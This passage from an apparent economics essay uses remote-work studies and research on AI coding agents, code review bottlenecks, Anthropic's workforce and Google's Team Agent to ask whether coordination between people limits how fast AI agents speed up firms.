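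The records also give a rough idea of how much of the job required people to work at the same time. Before the move, meetings and calls took up 10.2 of 44.7 working hours a week, or 23%, and the share was almost the same afterward. If agents did everything else instantly and the meetings and calls still took as long, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 4.4 times. Counting casual conversations at people's desks would lower this limit. The limit could be higher because many meetings exist only to coordinate work that agents would take over, although one trial of an AI tool left workers' meeting time unchanged.

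### When working hours stop overlapping

Employees who all work from home can still work at the same time. *Working Around the Clock*, by Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang, studies what happens when people lose shared hours, using the fact that cities change their clocks on different dates or not at all. When one office moves its clocks and another does not, two colleagues can lose about an hour of overlap overnight, while their jobs stay the same.

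The study covered 12,038 employees of a large multinational company before the pandemic. Colleagues' working days, which ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., overlapped by 5.7 hours on average, and the clock changes cut that overlap by 1.1 hours. Live communication fell by 11%, less than the 19% expected if it had shrunk in proportion to the overlap. The amount of email did not change noticeably, so people did not simply move their conversations to email.

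They moved some of their calls to the early morning or evening instead. Live communication outside working hours rose by 31% between managers and their direct reports and by 30% between members of the same team. It rose by only 8% between colleagues who had no close tie and were not both in jobs with a lot of nonroutine work. Most colleagues had little need to talk live. A manager and a direct report spent about 30 minutes a week on calls, meetings and chats, while a pair without close ties spent less than a minute and a half.

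People can therefore work together with less overlap in their working hours than their schedules suggest, but those who work closely together give up some of their own time to do so. Some can do this more easily than others. Men had 14% of their live communication outside working hours, and women had 9%. The average share was 9% in countries that limit the working week to between 35 and 39 hours, and 32% in countries with no legal limit.

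Few pairs of colleagues lost the hour for more than five weeks, and some may have put off conversations that could wait. A permanent gap could do more damage, or it could lead a company to reorganize so that it needs fewer conversations. The study did not measure whether any work was finished later.

The studies differ on whether writing replaces live contact. Written communication increased at Microsoft when people began working from home, but in the study of clock changes, email stayed flat. This is partly because Yang and colleagues treat instant messages as delayed communication, while *Working Around the Clock* counts them as live. A chat can be either, depending on how soon the other person answers.

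### What people lose by sitting apart

A company can also let people work from home on some days and bring them together on others. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, report a randomized trial of this arrangement among 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. From August 2021 to January 2022, the company let employees with odd-numbered birthdays work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even-numbered birthdays had to come in every day.

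Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. Bloom and colleagues found no difference between the groups in performance grades over the next two years or in how much code the engineers wrote. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but after the trial they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

The trial is good evidence that colleagues do not need to be together every day, but it was a mild test because everyone had the same three office days, so teams could still meet. Volunteers stayed home on about 55% of the days they were allowed to, and the others on about 40%, so a typical employee was away about one day a week. The results rule out a change of more than half a grade or 10% of the code written, but not a smaller one. If people at home made their colleagues in the office less productive, as the Microsoft results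 suggest they might, both groups would suffer and comparing them could miss the harm. Bloom and colleagues are not sure that their findings extend to people who come in one day a week or less.

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, found larger drawbacks to working apart among software engineers at a big American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. After the offices closed, everyone worked apart, so the researchers could measure the effect of sitting together by how much the difference between the two kinds of team shrank.

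Their main measure was the number of comments engineers received when colleagues reviewed their code. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team got 1.9 more comments on each program than those on split teams. When the offices closed, they lost most of that advantage, and the feedback they received fell by 18.3%. Comments from people on other teams did not change, so it is unlikely that the teams that sat together just had projects that needed more review.

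All these comments were written online, so colleagues could have made them from anywhere. Sitting together seems to have led people to write more to each other, partly because they asked more follow-up questions. A firm that replaces conversations with messages may therefore end up with fewer useful messages too.

The full benefit of sitting together depended on the whole team being there, which made it something like a small-scale joint switch. Engineers on teams split by a ten-minute walk received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states. Two engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if even one teammate worked elsewhere, probably because the team then held its daily meeting by video.

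Sitting together also reduced output. After the retailer asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers on teams based in one city wrote 11.7% fewer programs a month than those on scattered teams, but they were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug (the average was 3.5%). Experienced engineers wrote less because they spent time helping others, and newer engineers' code improved the most.

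This may explain why the Trip.com trial found so little harm. Its participants had been with the company for 6.4 years on average, and Trip.com excluded interns and staff on probation because they needed to learn on site. The retailer's engineers were 29 years old on average and had been there for 1.4 years. Much of the benefit of sitting together appears to be training, which affects later work more than current output.

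The retailer responded by hiring experienced people. Fewer than a third of the engineers it hired while its offices were closed were under 29, compared with more than half before and after. National data suggest that other employers did the same. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment rose by 0.88 percentage points among college graduates under 29 in jobs that people can do remotely, and fell slightly among older graduates in the same jobs. There was no similar change in jobs that people have to do in person.

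This matters for measuring how fast AI replaces people, because many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI could do. Emanuel and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's exposure to generative AI and found that the gap remained. It had also opened before AI tools were widespread. By their rough calculation, remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment over the period. Attributing the whole rise to AI replacing junior staff therefore probably overestimates AI's effect in those years. The data end in 2024, before agents could do much of this work, so AI may account for more of any rise since then.

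### Why going to the office pays when others go

Engineers who go to the office to see colleagues may find that many of them stayed home. Under the retailer's three-day policy, engineers on teams based in one city came in on 41% of weekdays and found 64% of their teammates there. Engineers on teams spread across cities came in on 39% of weekdays but found only 33% of their teammates there.

In *Remote Work and City Structure*, Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025) model this problem for whole cities. Working downtown requires a commute, but it is more valuable when other people do it too, so the same city can settle into one of two stable outcomes, one with full offices and one with many people working from home.

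Suppose a city has 100 office workers. Thirty like the office so much that they come in even if it is empty, and ten never come in. The other 60 come in only if a day at the office is worth more to them than the commute, which costs them $25 in money and time. To them, a day at the office is worth $40 multiplied by the share of workers who are there.

| Workers in the office | Value of a day there | What the 60 do if the commute costs $25 | What they do if it costs $10 |
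|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $36 | Keep coming | Keep coming |
| 30 | $12 | Stay home | Come back |

With a $25 commute, attendance is stable at either 90 or 30 workers. The tipping point is 62.5 workers, where a day at the office is worth $25. Suppose 90 people came in before the pandemic and a lockdown then emptied the offices. When it ends, the 30 enthusiasts return, but the other 60 stay home because a day downtown is now worth only $12, even though neither the work nor the commute has changed. Each of the 60 would be $11 a day better off if they all returned, but anyone who returned alone would lose money.

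With a $10 commute, the 30 enthusiasts are enough to bring everyone else back, so the lockdown has no lasting effect. In the full model, too, only cities with two stable outcomes get stuck with little commuting, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The model also includes the cost of changing habits, such as setting up a home office or buying a car, which gives people another reason not to switch.

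Cell-phone data fit this pattern. Monte and colleagues find that commuting trips in the largest American cities, which are the most likely to have two stable outcomes, have settled at about 60% of their pre-pandemic level, while trips in smaller cities have fully recovered. An earlier version of *Remote Work and City Structure* estimates that residents' welfare loss averaged 2.3% in cities with two stable outcomes.

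Other data also suggest that remote work has lasted. *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, a set of slides Bloom, Han and Liang presented in October 2024, reports that Americans spent about 25% of workdays at home, five times the 2019 share. Office occupancy had been flat since 2023 at about half its 2019 level. Employers' requests to return to the office have had a limited effect. When the online retailer asked employees to come in three days a week, they averaged 1.9, and when it had earlier asked for two days, they averaged 0.6.

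Coordination is one possible explanation, but people may also have stayed home because they discovered remote work was better than they had expected, as Trip.com's managers did. Large cities also tend to have longer commutes and more jobs that people can do on a laptop, so they might have kept more remote work even if nobody cared who else was at the office. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to bring everyone back for a few months and then let them choose. The offices should stay full if coordination is the problem and empty again if people simply prefer to work at home.

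### How far the comparison with agents holds

Remote work partly supports the view that agents will replace human work quickly. Much of the live contact in offices before 2020 turned out to be unnecessary for getting the month's work done. At HCL, losing that contact mainly led to longer hours, which matter less for agents because an extra hour of machine time is usually cheap. A firm might accept a 19% loss of efficiency from an agent if the agent costs a tenth as much as an employee.

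Agents also do not have working hours. Someone in Singapore can question an agent in the evening without keeping a colleague in New York up or waiting for them to start work. This removes the time-zone problem between a person and an agent, but not between two people who both have to agree. Remote work may have made the agents' job easier too, by moving more spoken discussions into messages and documents that agents can read.

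The pandemic also ended a stalemate. Before 2020, a firm that wanted to work remotely had to persuade its customers and suppliers to meet by video. The pandemic forced them all to do so in the same month. The five-party invoicing switch could happen just as suddenly if something forced all five to act.

So far, AI has not produced a shock of this kind. A powerful new model makes switching more attractive, but it does not force firms to switch, as office closures did. Firms can keep using people while they watch what happens to their competitors. A regulator's deadline for electronic invoices would be a closer parallel. Even then, the change would last only if firms still preferred it after the pressure ended. Small cities went through the same pandemic as large ones, for example, but their commuters returned to the office afterward.

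The comparison between remote workers and AI agents is weakest on the workers themselves. A lawyer who starts working from home can still sign a contract and is still responsible for it. Colleagues still know what the lawyer is good at, and the lawyer still knows which of them to ask about an odd clause. An agent that takes over the lawyer's work does not automatically have any of this. The firm has to decide what the agent may approve and who answers for its mistakes, and the other party to the contract has to accept those decisions.

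There is evidence that companies working remotely relied partly on relationships and skills their employees had built in person. At HCL, employees who had been with the company longer kept meeting their goals, while output fell slightly among newer ones. At Microsoft, people relied more on the collaborators they already had. The retailer's engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic still wrote better code than those who had not when everybody was at home, and were about 3 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug.

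An agent may be more like a new employee who has never met the team, and new employees lost the most from working apart. But some of their difficulties were social. The engineers asked fewer follow-up questions when they were not sitting with their teammates, and women in particular asked fewer people for help. A firm can instruct an agent to ask whenever it is unsure and give it the records of every past review, although these will not include advice nobody wrote down.

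The people who answer the questions would then become the constraint. While the retailer's offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code base than those on split teams, a large difference given that engineers typically wrote about two. Agents that asked as many questions as junior engineers could take up more of the senior engineers' time, because a firm can add agents much faster than it can hire people.

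Remote work also left most of the organization unchanged. HCL could send its staff home within weeks because each person kept the same manager, customers and monthly goals. The move tested whether people could do their existing jobs apart from each other, without anyone having to decide which jobs should still exist. A company has to make that decision when it gives whole workflows to agents.

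## Whether faster individual work makes a firm faster

Many companies have introduced AI much as HCL introduced remote work. Each employee gets a new way to do the same job, and the organization around the job stays as it was. If colleagues' steps set the pace, individuals at these companies should speed up while the company as a whole barely does. Pass-through measures how much of the individual gain reaches the firm:

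pass-through = percentage gain in the firm's output / percentage gain in individual speed

For example, if engineers write 30% more code in the same time and their company finishes 6% more software, pass-through is 20%. High pass-through would be strong evidence against a coordination constraint. Low pass-through is harder to interpret, because the extra work may be waiting for a colleague, or it may be poor or unwanted.

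### Email and meetings at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot could draft and summarize emails, help write documents and summarize video meetings. This early assistant responded to requests but could not take over a workflow as an agent can. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft.

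The latest version of the paper reports that in the second half of the trial, the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. The May 2025 version gave a saving of 1.3 hours averaged over everyone with access, and 3.6 hours, or 31% of email time, for people who used the tool in more than half of the weeks. Much of the difference between the two-hour and 3.6-hour figures arises because the latest version counts more people as users and so averages the saving over a larger group. The 3.6 hours is the 1.3-hour average divided by the share of workers who became regular users because they had access, which must have been about 36%.

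Time in meetings did not change significantly, although workers used Copilot in video meetings more than anywhere else. They finished documents somewhat faster but did not write significantly more of them. Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed only what they could change without coordinating with others.

That explanation is plausible, but the trial was a weak test of it. Copilot could speed up answering an email but could only summarize a meeting, so its limited abilities may explain the result. The typical worker also had just one close colleague with access, and a team will not cancel its weekly meeting because two members can read a summary. Workers who had more close colleagues with access behaved much the same, but each firm could buy only 300 licenses, so few large departments could have switched together.

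The trial suggests that the organization matters, since the firm people worked for explained 26% of the variation in how often they used Copilot, compared with 12% for their own earlier work habits. But Dillon and colleagues did not measure output, so the trial cannot show how much the firms gained from the time saved.

### From more code to finished software

Software companies are a better place to measure pass-through because they record nearly every step. An engineer saves code changes in small batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, the engineer opens a pull request to ask a colleague to check the changes before they become part of the main code. The colleague can approve them, comment or send them back. Many companies also list planned work as "issues" in a program called Jira and close each issue once the finished code is in use.

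Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million of these records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each adopter with those at firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the adoption dates depend largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. But a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be quick at other things.

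They updated the paper on November 14, 2026. The German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, in *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the new sample as 720,542 developers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) describes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopts AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
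| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished issues | No significant rise, and at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

In the August version, commits also rose by 20%. If finished issues rose by 12%, the most those estimates allow, pass-through would be 40% measured against lines of code and about half measured against pull requests. In the November version, it is 31% and 38%, respectively. The new estimate for finished issues is slightly above 12%, which is a reason to reconsider any conclusion drawn in August that agents did nothing for output. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, had little effect on finished work in either version.

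*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and found an even larger gap. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools wrote 17.3 times as much code as before and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but released only 1.3 times as much software. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model.

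Most of that drop occurs before any colleague sees the code. Between lines of code and pull requests, the multiple falls from 17.3 to 2.5, perhaps because AI writes long-winded code or developers throw much of it away. Review and later steps can explain only the fall from 2.5 to 1.3, and even that may not all come from waiting for colleagues, since some developers on GitHub work alone. The study is therefore good evidence that writing code is a small part of producing software, but weaker evidence about coordination.

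So far, companies that adopt agents have not noticeably reduced employment. The August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment after adoption. Its estimate for engineers is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

### How review can absorb the gain

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the amount of code and its quality, and the combined effect can make review a bottleneck.

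A simplified example shows how. Suppose a team has 150 hours a week for review, and a change that fails its review goes back to the author and then needs another. If writing does not hold the team up,

changes finished per week = review hours × share of reviews that end in approval / hours per review

| | Changes written | Share approved | Hours per review | Changes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
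| Before agents | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 100 |
| More code, same quality | 130 | 0.8 | 1 | 120 |
| More code, lower quality | 130 | 0.7 | 1 | 105 |
| The same, with slower reviews | 130 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 95 |

Before agents, the team needs only 125 hours for review, so writing limits output. In the third row, writing rises 30% but output rises only 5%, and 25 more unfinished changes accumulate every week. In the last row, the team finishes less than it did without agents.

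The team could fix the problem in the third row by moving 36 hours a week from writing code to review, and it should have those hours because agents save writing time. Firms seem to be making this shift. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved still rose by 56%.

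One reason may be that not every engineer can review every change. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. A company can hire more engineers, but they may need months to understand an old billing system well enough to judge a change to it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review improves only at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

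### Waiting for a colleague's attention

A slow review is a coordination constraint but not a synchronization constraint, because the author can submit a change in the evening and the reviewer can read it the next morning. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer whose work only one senior colleague was allowed to approve, and that this colleague looked at it about once a week. The senior engineer could have shortened the wait without a meeting by looking more often, or the company could have added a second approver.

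Suppose a reviewer can approve ten changes a day and receives five. Under the queueing formula from the lawyer's example, if 36% more arrive, the average time to approval rises by 56%, the same as the increase in the November data. This happens even if every change is as good as before and the reviewer is far from fully busy. Volume alone could therefore produce the longer wait, but it would not explain why reviewers also left 39% more comments on each change.

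The distinction matters because a firm has more ways to shorten a queue than to find a time when busy people are all free. To shorten a queue, it can add reviewers, ask for smaller changes or approve minor ones without review. Of the evidence on AI tools described here, only the Copilot trial's finding that meeting time did not change is relevant to the need for people to act together.

### Other explanations for low pass-through

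The extra code may be worse. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that agents raised commits by 28% to 38% across 441 software projects, but also made the code more complicated. Among projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent rather than an AI code editor, adopting the agent raised complexity by an estimated 53% if the team had not saved written instructions for its AI tools with the code, and by 27% if it had. Careful teams may be more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. If poor code is the main problem, the limit is the agents' capability, and better agents should remove it without any change in how colleagues work together.

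Bug reports did not rise significantly in the November data. The code may have been good, or reviewers may have caught the faults before customers did. Other research does not settle the question. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies reach opposite conclusions, even from the same data, about whether AI-written changes are larger, whether reviewers accept them more often and how much effort they take to review.

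Finished issues may also be a poor measure of output. If engineers used agents to take on bigger tasks, the company could produce more without closing more issues. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no sign that issues had grown. Their check would probably miss some improvements in quality. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, suggests that engineers may spend the saved time on more testing or cleaning up old code. Planning also limits how many issues a company can close. If managers plan 100 issues for a quarter, faster engineers will run out of work until the managers plan more, which is also a coordination delay.

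Some of the extra work may have little value. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A larger share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are not very good or customers take time to discover them, and the data cannot show which. A firm whose customers do not want more software would gain nothing from faster review.

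Finally, agents are new. Chen and Stratton's estimate for finished issues rose between August and November, when they added five months of data. Over those months the agents improved and firms had longer to learn to use them, but the sample of firms also changed. The increase is therefore only suggestive, though it fits the productivity J-curve. If pass-through keeps rising as firms gain experience, the low figures from 2026 will turn out to reflect a transition period.

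### Whether AI review is removing the bottleneck

An AI system can read a pull request within minutes, so the obvious remedy is to have AI review the code that AI writes. Woodruff reports that by November 2026, 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's updated data had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The tools may still be useful, because the teams with the longest queues may be the keenest to try them. Developers said it helped more when the company gave people time for review, authors checked their work before submitting it, and reviewers focused on the most important concerns.

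In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publication LeadDev, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI review, so it stands to gain if firms see review as a bottleneck and AI as the remedy.

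AI code review probably saves little time if a person must still approve every change, because that person has to read the AI's comments as well as the code. The firm saves time when it lets the AI's approval replace the person's.

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

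The company closed the gap mostly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. When people did review AI-written changes, approval took about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing its human reviewers, who had not become faster.

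This study is the best evidence that a firm can escape the bottleneck without waiting for its reviewers. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss problems that take a year to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands. The researchers also had no record of finished issues, so they could not tell whether twice as many pull requests meant twice as much useful software. The company had newer code than many others, did not limit spending on AI tools and wanted to use AI heavily, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

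At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, people seem to have responded to the extra code by reviewing it more thoroughly. Woodruff mentions one company from their interviews that began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code after such code caused outages. That rule lengthens the queue, but because it comes from a lack of trust, the company could drop it as soon as it believed the agents were reliable, without asking anyone outside to change.

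## Whether agents can work without waiting for people

If a senior engineer must approve every AI-written change, agents sit idle whenever that engineer is busy. This idle time should be greatest at companies that have given agents much of their work, as Anthropic has in engineering, sales, contracts and accounting. Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for people, but its staff still produce much more than before.

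### Agents and staff at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's workforce. It combines employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and staff surveys with 17 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (腾讯科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the study. By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. But agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

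The six-to-one ratio compares the running time of sessions that employees directed with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee. It excludes agents that ran without an employee directing them and, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), any wait longer than 30 minutes. Its meaning depends on whether shorter waits count as running time. If agents wait 80% of the time, the average employee has about six sessions open at once and only 1.2 active if those waits count, or about 30 open and six active if they don't. An hour of an agent's running time is also hard to compare with an hour of human work, since an agent can write in a minute what would take a person an afternoon.

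Employees now use more of their sessions to manage agents, for example by writing standing instructions, building dashboards and setting one agent to check another's work. The share of sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the researchers measured a share of sessions, which they classified using summaries of the chats. Sessions vary in length and people also work outside them, so the figure does not show how much of the week goes to managing agents. In an April 2026 staff survey, a fifth of the answers about how AI had changed people's work described a shift from doing the work to managing agents.

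Calendars show that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth explains part of this, since the company tripled in size and hired heavily in sales, finance and recruiting, where people may meet more often. Meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody, so the changing mix of jobs is not the whole explanation. But those staff also had three times as many coworkers, and Wilmers and colleagues had no equally fast-growing company without agents for comparison.

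IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the increase in meetings to the importance of trust and accountability between people. Several employees said they could not do without face-to-face coordination. Some of the extra meetings are themselves output, such as the 30% more customer meetings that one employee said automation had freed time for. In an earlier Anthropic study (2025), some staff said they worked less with colleagues as they used AI more. Agents may therefore replace quick questions to a colleague but not longer discussions.

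Meeting time stayed the same in the Copilot trial and rose at Anthropic, so neither result is evidence that agents will soon free people from meetings. At HCL, where meetings and calls took 23% of the week, a 20% increase in that time would lower the limit on the overall speed-up from about 4.4 times to 3.7.

Engineers made five times as many code commits as they had six months earlier, sales staff closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, the researchers followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet. Commits rose significantly after adoption. To check quality, 腾讯科技 also reports a comparison of agent-written code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the code base. Engineers deleted or reversed the two at similar rates over the next 90 days.

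Wilmers and colleagues caution that more code is not necessarily better code or better for the business, and that the engineers who adopt new tools are not a random group. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, much of the increase in code did not lead to finished work, so a fivefold rise in commits probably overstates the gain in finished software. Anthropic also sells the agents, and outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study because the company was about to list its shares.

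Agents reduced the demand for some workers even though they had to wait for people. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although total technical hiring grew. About a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Outside Anthropic, people at 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also described reduced hiring, but few layoffs.

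### When attention becomes the limit

The 80% is a share of the agents' time. It does not mean that employees spend 80% of their week answering agents, or that the company would produce five times as much if employees answered immediately. Idle agents cost little, because most of the expense comes from the text an agent processes and produces. Similarly, an office buys enough printers that nobody has to queue, even though the printers are idle most of the day. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

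A simple calculation shows how long waits and large gains can occur together. Suppose each agent works for w minutes and then needs r minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. If one person serves n agents,

rounds finished per hour = n × 60/(w + r), up to a maximum of 60/r

Take w = 8 and r = 2:

| Agents | Rounds finished per hour | Share of the person's time used | Share of each agent's time spent idle |
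|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 18 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 30 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 30 | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 30 | 100% | 80% |

A person's attention becomes the limit at five agents. With 20 agents, each is idle 80% of the time, as at Anthropic, but the person still finishes five times as much as with one. A single agent would also be idle 80% of the time if it worked for eight minutes and then waited 32 minutes while the person was in a meeting. The idle time alone therefore does not show whether Anthropic's employees have reached the limit of their attention.

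It can be efficient to leave some agents idle. If working times and reply times vary at random, five agents finish only about 24 rounds an hour, because sometimes several need the person at once and at other times none do. Ten agents finish almost 30. When a person's time costs much more than an agent's, a firm should want a few agents waiting.

Faster agents do not raise the limit. If each agent did its eight minutes of work in two, two agents would keep the person fully busy, and the maximum would still be 30 rounds an hour. Agents that did twice as much work between stops, without needing more attention at each stop, would double what the person could get done.

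It is also hard to keep the person's part to two minutes. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers have to skip most of the text and rely on tests, summaries or other agents' checks.

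Agents also communicate urgency poorly. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. If understanding each request takes an extra minute, the maximum in the example falls from 30 rounds an hour to 20. Some employees have responded by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

How much the need for human attention limits replacement depends on how long the work took without agents. If a person would need 20 minutes to do each round by hand, they would finish three an hour alone, compared with 30 with agents. A firm that needed no more work than before could do it with a tenth of the staff, even though its agents would still be waiting for the remaining workers.

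### Putting an agent on a team

At Anthropic, most agents wait for the employee who started the session. An agent that joined a team as a colleague could get what it needed from anyone on the team, and might act without asking. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Team Agent, the Google agent that shared an unfinished poster. It had its own account, so it could join chats, comment on documents and file bug reports. Over five months, it gave more than 11,000 responses on over 20 teams.

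The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams and deliberately included both admirers and critics. The interviews therefore show what kinds of things happened but not how often. The study did not measure output.

Team Agent sometimes ended a wait. One engineer had sent a technical lead a design document, but the lead lost track of it in the chat. A month later, the lead asked Team Agent for a good design document. It found that one, and the lead approved it. The agent also found a software fault in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

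It was much worse at judging whom to involve. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently treating an executive as someone who fixes them. It also treated old drafts as current. Developers arrived one morning to find their documents full of comments about supposed errors, many of which were differences between versions. They lost time sorting through the comments.

Team Agent's replies could also stop people from helping each other. When it answered a request for help in a chat, colleagues assumed somebody was handling the problem, even if the answer was useless. This is a failure of assignment, because people can't tell from a reply in a team chat who is responsible.

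Private information was harder to manage. Team Agent was allowed to read the folder that held the poster, but that did not give it permission to share the contents. To protect private conversations, the developers prevented the agent from using them in group chats. A good program manager can act on what a colleague says in private without revealing it, but this restriction kept the agent from doing so. Some people moved discussions about hiring to places the agent could not read. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff are discouraged from working privately in unlogged meetings and messages, according to the workforce study. Agents need less help when they can see more of a team's discussions, but people may speak less freely in front of them.

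*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how opinions of an AI teammate change. In this classroom experiment, 17 teams of undergraduates had an AI teammate in weekly online discussions of about ten minutes over five weeks. The agent challenged quick agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members to speak in the other eight. The 48 students whose data were analyzed found the agent more helpful in weeks when it contributed more, and their earlier trust in AI did not predict their ratings.

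The students rated the encouraging agent less helpful throughout. Yet teams with that agent rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end. The agent may have slowly helped them, or they may have bonded over their annoyance with it, since the teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve most. Every team had an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether teams do better with one, let alone whether an agent could replace a student.

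### Missing skill or retained authority

An agent may stop because it lacks the skill to continue, or because someone wants to make the next decision. If most waiting comes from missing skill, it should shrink as models improve. Waiting could last much longer where people choose to keep decisions for themselves.

There is good evidence that agents have had to wait for people partly because they lacked skill. Charts in *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2025 study, show that over six months the number of times a person had to step in during a task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input roughly doubled, to 21. *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (Axios, January 2026) quoted Peter McCrory, one of the economists behind the workforce study, as saying that Claude struggled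 most with the most complex tasks people gave it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The skill of the person matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. An expert may anticipate the agent's questions and answer them at the start. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People may do the planning because agents plan badly or because they want to choose the goal themselves.

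Some of Team Agent's users wanted to keep control. One insisted on making the decisions because "we're paid to make those decisions." A manager thought people should keep some responsibilities so that they could get better at them and advance in their careers. Making the agent more capable would not resolve either concern, and might strengthen the second.

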